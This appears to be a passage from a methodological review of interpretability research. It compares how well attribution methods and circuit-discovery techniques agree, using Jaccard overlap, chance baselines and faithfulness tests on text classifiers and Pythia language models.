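Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured the effect for text. They used four datasets and four pretrained language models, each with a small classifier on top. They compared the top 25% of tokens in each text between two models trained from different random starts, then between a trained model and a copy whose classifier had random weights. The table gives the average Jaccard index over all 16 combinations of dataset and language model. The last column uses the trained–untrained figure as the chance level for two trained models.

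| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.15, so all four methods look consistent under the size-matched null. With the untrained model as the baseline, only SHAP has a corrected score well above zero.

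However, the comparison may be unfair to the gradient-based methods because only the untrained copy's classifier had random weights. Its encoder, which does most of the computation, came from the first model. If training also adjusted the encoders, the untrained copy had more weights in common with the first model than the other trained model did.

Zafar and colleagues also deleted tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. Even on untrained models, every method needed fewer deletions than random scores did, which they count as a failure. But an untrained model still computes its output from the tokens, so an accurate method should beat random scores there too. The result still supports their advice to measure fidelity on an untrained model for comparison.

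*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same test on attention-based scores from models trained with a new method. Four trained models had an average Jaccard index of 0.49 with one another and 0.20 with an untrained model, which gives a corrected score of 0.37.

List length can distort these comparisons. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) argue that scoring whole sentences gives more robust explanations than scoring tokens. When they applied SHAP to film reviews, the top 25% of sentences for a trained and an untrained model had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for tokens. But short lists often have no overlap by chance. In a review of 12 sentences, two random sets of three have no overlap 38% of the time, while in a text of 200 tokens, two random sets of 50 almost always overlap. With Integrated Gradients, sentences did worse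 than tokens on this test.

These studies all compare one method's results on two models. A baseline for agreement between methods would compare two methods on the same random model. For circuits, the analyst has to fix the number of edges, because a random network can't perform the task and so a rule such as "recover 85% of the behaviour" can't be applied. The random edge sets in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* come from trained networks, so they don't measure how much two methods would overlap on an untrained network.

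### High overlap with different effects

Two circuits can share most of their components and still behave differently. Hanna and colleagues test a circuit by running the model on the original prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the altered prompt. They rescale the performance so that 0 is the whole model's performance on the altered prompt and 1 is its performance on the original, and call the result faithfulness.

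For the indirect-object task, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the hand-built circuit's components had a faithfulness of zero. The equivalent circuit for the date-range task had a faithfulness of 0.51. On subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits of around 250 edges overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than EAP-IG circuits did, but were much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think the EAP circuits were less faithful because they lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block.

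Rank correlation over all edges was also misleading. Activation patching had a higher Kendall's tau with EAP than with EAP-IG, although EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits and often more so. EAP-IG agreed better with activation patching only among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for the task.

Overlap still carries some information about function. Across nine tasks, the Jaccard index between two circuits' components correlated at 0.86 with how faithful one circuit was on the other's task. But Hanna and colleagues point out that the outcome is easy to predict when overlap is close to zero or complete. Moderate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had an index of 0.58, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had only 0.20 on categories.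 The Jaccard index is symmetric, so it can't predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it perform other tasks.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, two methods agree far above chance, but only one finds a working circuit. The paper tested how well language models copy a word from earlier in a sequence. It ran the deletion algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, then kept the same number of top-scoring edges from EAP-IG. The chance levels in the table are calculated from the average circuit sizes.

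| Pythia model | Chance Jaccard | Observed Jaccard | Accuracy, deletion algorithm | Accuracy, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 410M | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 1.4B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

In the largest model, the overlap was about 20 times the chance level, but one method's circuits got 88% of examples right and the other's got 2%. According to the paper, EAP-IG scores edges independently, so the top edges may not connect into a working circuit. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover at least half of the model's accuracy.

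### Low overlap with the same effect

The main experiment in the same paper found the reverse. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model must predict the target. The researchers made versions with words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and ran the deletion algorithm on three samples of each version.

In the largest model, circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, so the model might process rare and common words slightly differently.

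The researchers started with the edges common to all five versions and added the edges found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the version those edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010. Edges that seemed specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones. In the four larger models, the researchers transferred the internal state at one layer from one prompt to another. The models then produced the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, even when the prompts came from different bands.

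Repeated runs on the same band also produced circuits with different edges. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit performed about as well on the other samples' test data as on its own. Low overlap here seems to mean that many sets of edges can perform similarly well.

The agreement on individual examples is weaker evidence. In models of 160M parameters or more, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples, but two circuits that are each right 92% of the time would match on 85% of examples by chance. Kappa, which Mahale used for the same purpose, would be more informative because it corrects for chance agreement.

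Whether to compare members or effects depends on the claim. Someone who plans to edit or monitor particular heads needs methods that select the same heads. Someone who claims that two circuits implement the same mechanism needs to compare their effects, and can do so by running each circuit on the other's inputs, with random circuits of the same size as a control.

The test should keep only the edges that the method selected. Many studies instead keep all outgoing edges from every selected component, which can make an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this for the edges common to all five versions, accuracy rose by between 0.22 and 0.85, depending on the model.

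### Models with a known mechanism

A circuit that performs well may not contain the components the model normally uses. Checking whether it does requires a model with a known mechanism. Gevaert and colleagues describe an image dataset that researchers made by pasting objects into background scenes. The researchers trained models to classify either the object or the background, so they knew roughly which pixels should matter. For circuits, Sheng and Fu list Tracr, InterpBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as environments that make it easier to test whether a method recovers the right circuit.

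A task's design doesn't guarantee how a model will solve it, as the composition screen showed for DNA motifs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore checked its models before using them as a control. The researchers trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. One cue means the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other means it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, switching off attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and switching off MLP blocks did the opposite.

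The researchers then ran circuit discovery on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789, and each worked almost perfectly on other samples of that rule. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and adding the components specific to one rule did not help on the other. In these models, high overlap went with a shared mechanism.

But 0.211 is above the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone, even though the two rules rely on different groups of components. The circuits may share edges with general functions, such as passing on the answer. So overlap above chance doesn't establish that two circuits use the same mechanism.

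When the correct answers are known, researchers can also check whether methods tend to make the same mistakes, which determines how strongly their agreement supports their results. Suppose ten of 100 units are important, and two methods each select ten units, five of them correct. In both rows of the table, the methods choose their correct units independently.

| Wrong selections | Units shared on average | Share of these that are correct |
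|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8 | 90% |
| Identical | 7.5 | 33% |

The argument for treating agreement as evidence depends on the first row, where the methods make independent mistakes. In that case, a unit that both methods select is much more likely to be correct than a unit from either list alone, which is correct half the time. Methods from different families probably come closer to making independent mistakes than methods that share a formula.

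In the second row, identical mistakes raise feature agreement from 0.28 to 0.75, even though only a third of the shared units are correct and all the units on which the methods disagree are correct. A common factor such as the input could cause this by making both methods favour the same irrelevant features.

A benchmark could test which row is closer to the truth for a given pair of methods by comparing how often units are correct when both methods select them and when only one does. If the shared units aren't correct more often, agreement between the two methods is no reason to trust the result, even if that agreement is far above chance.
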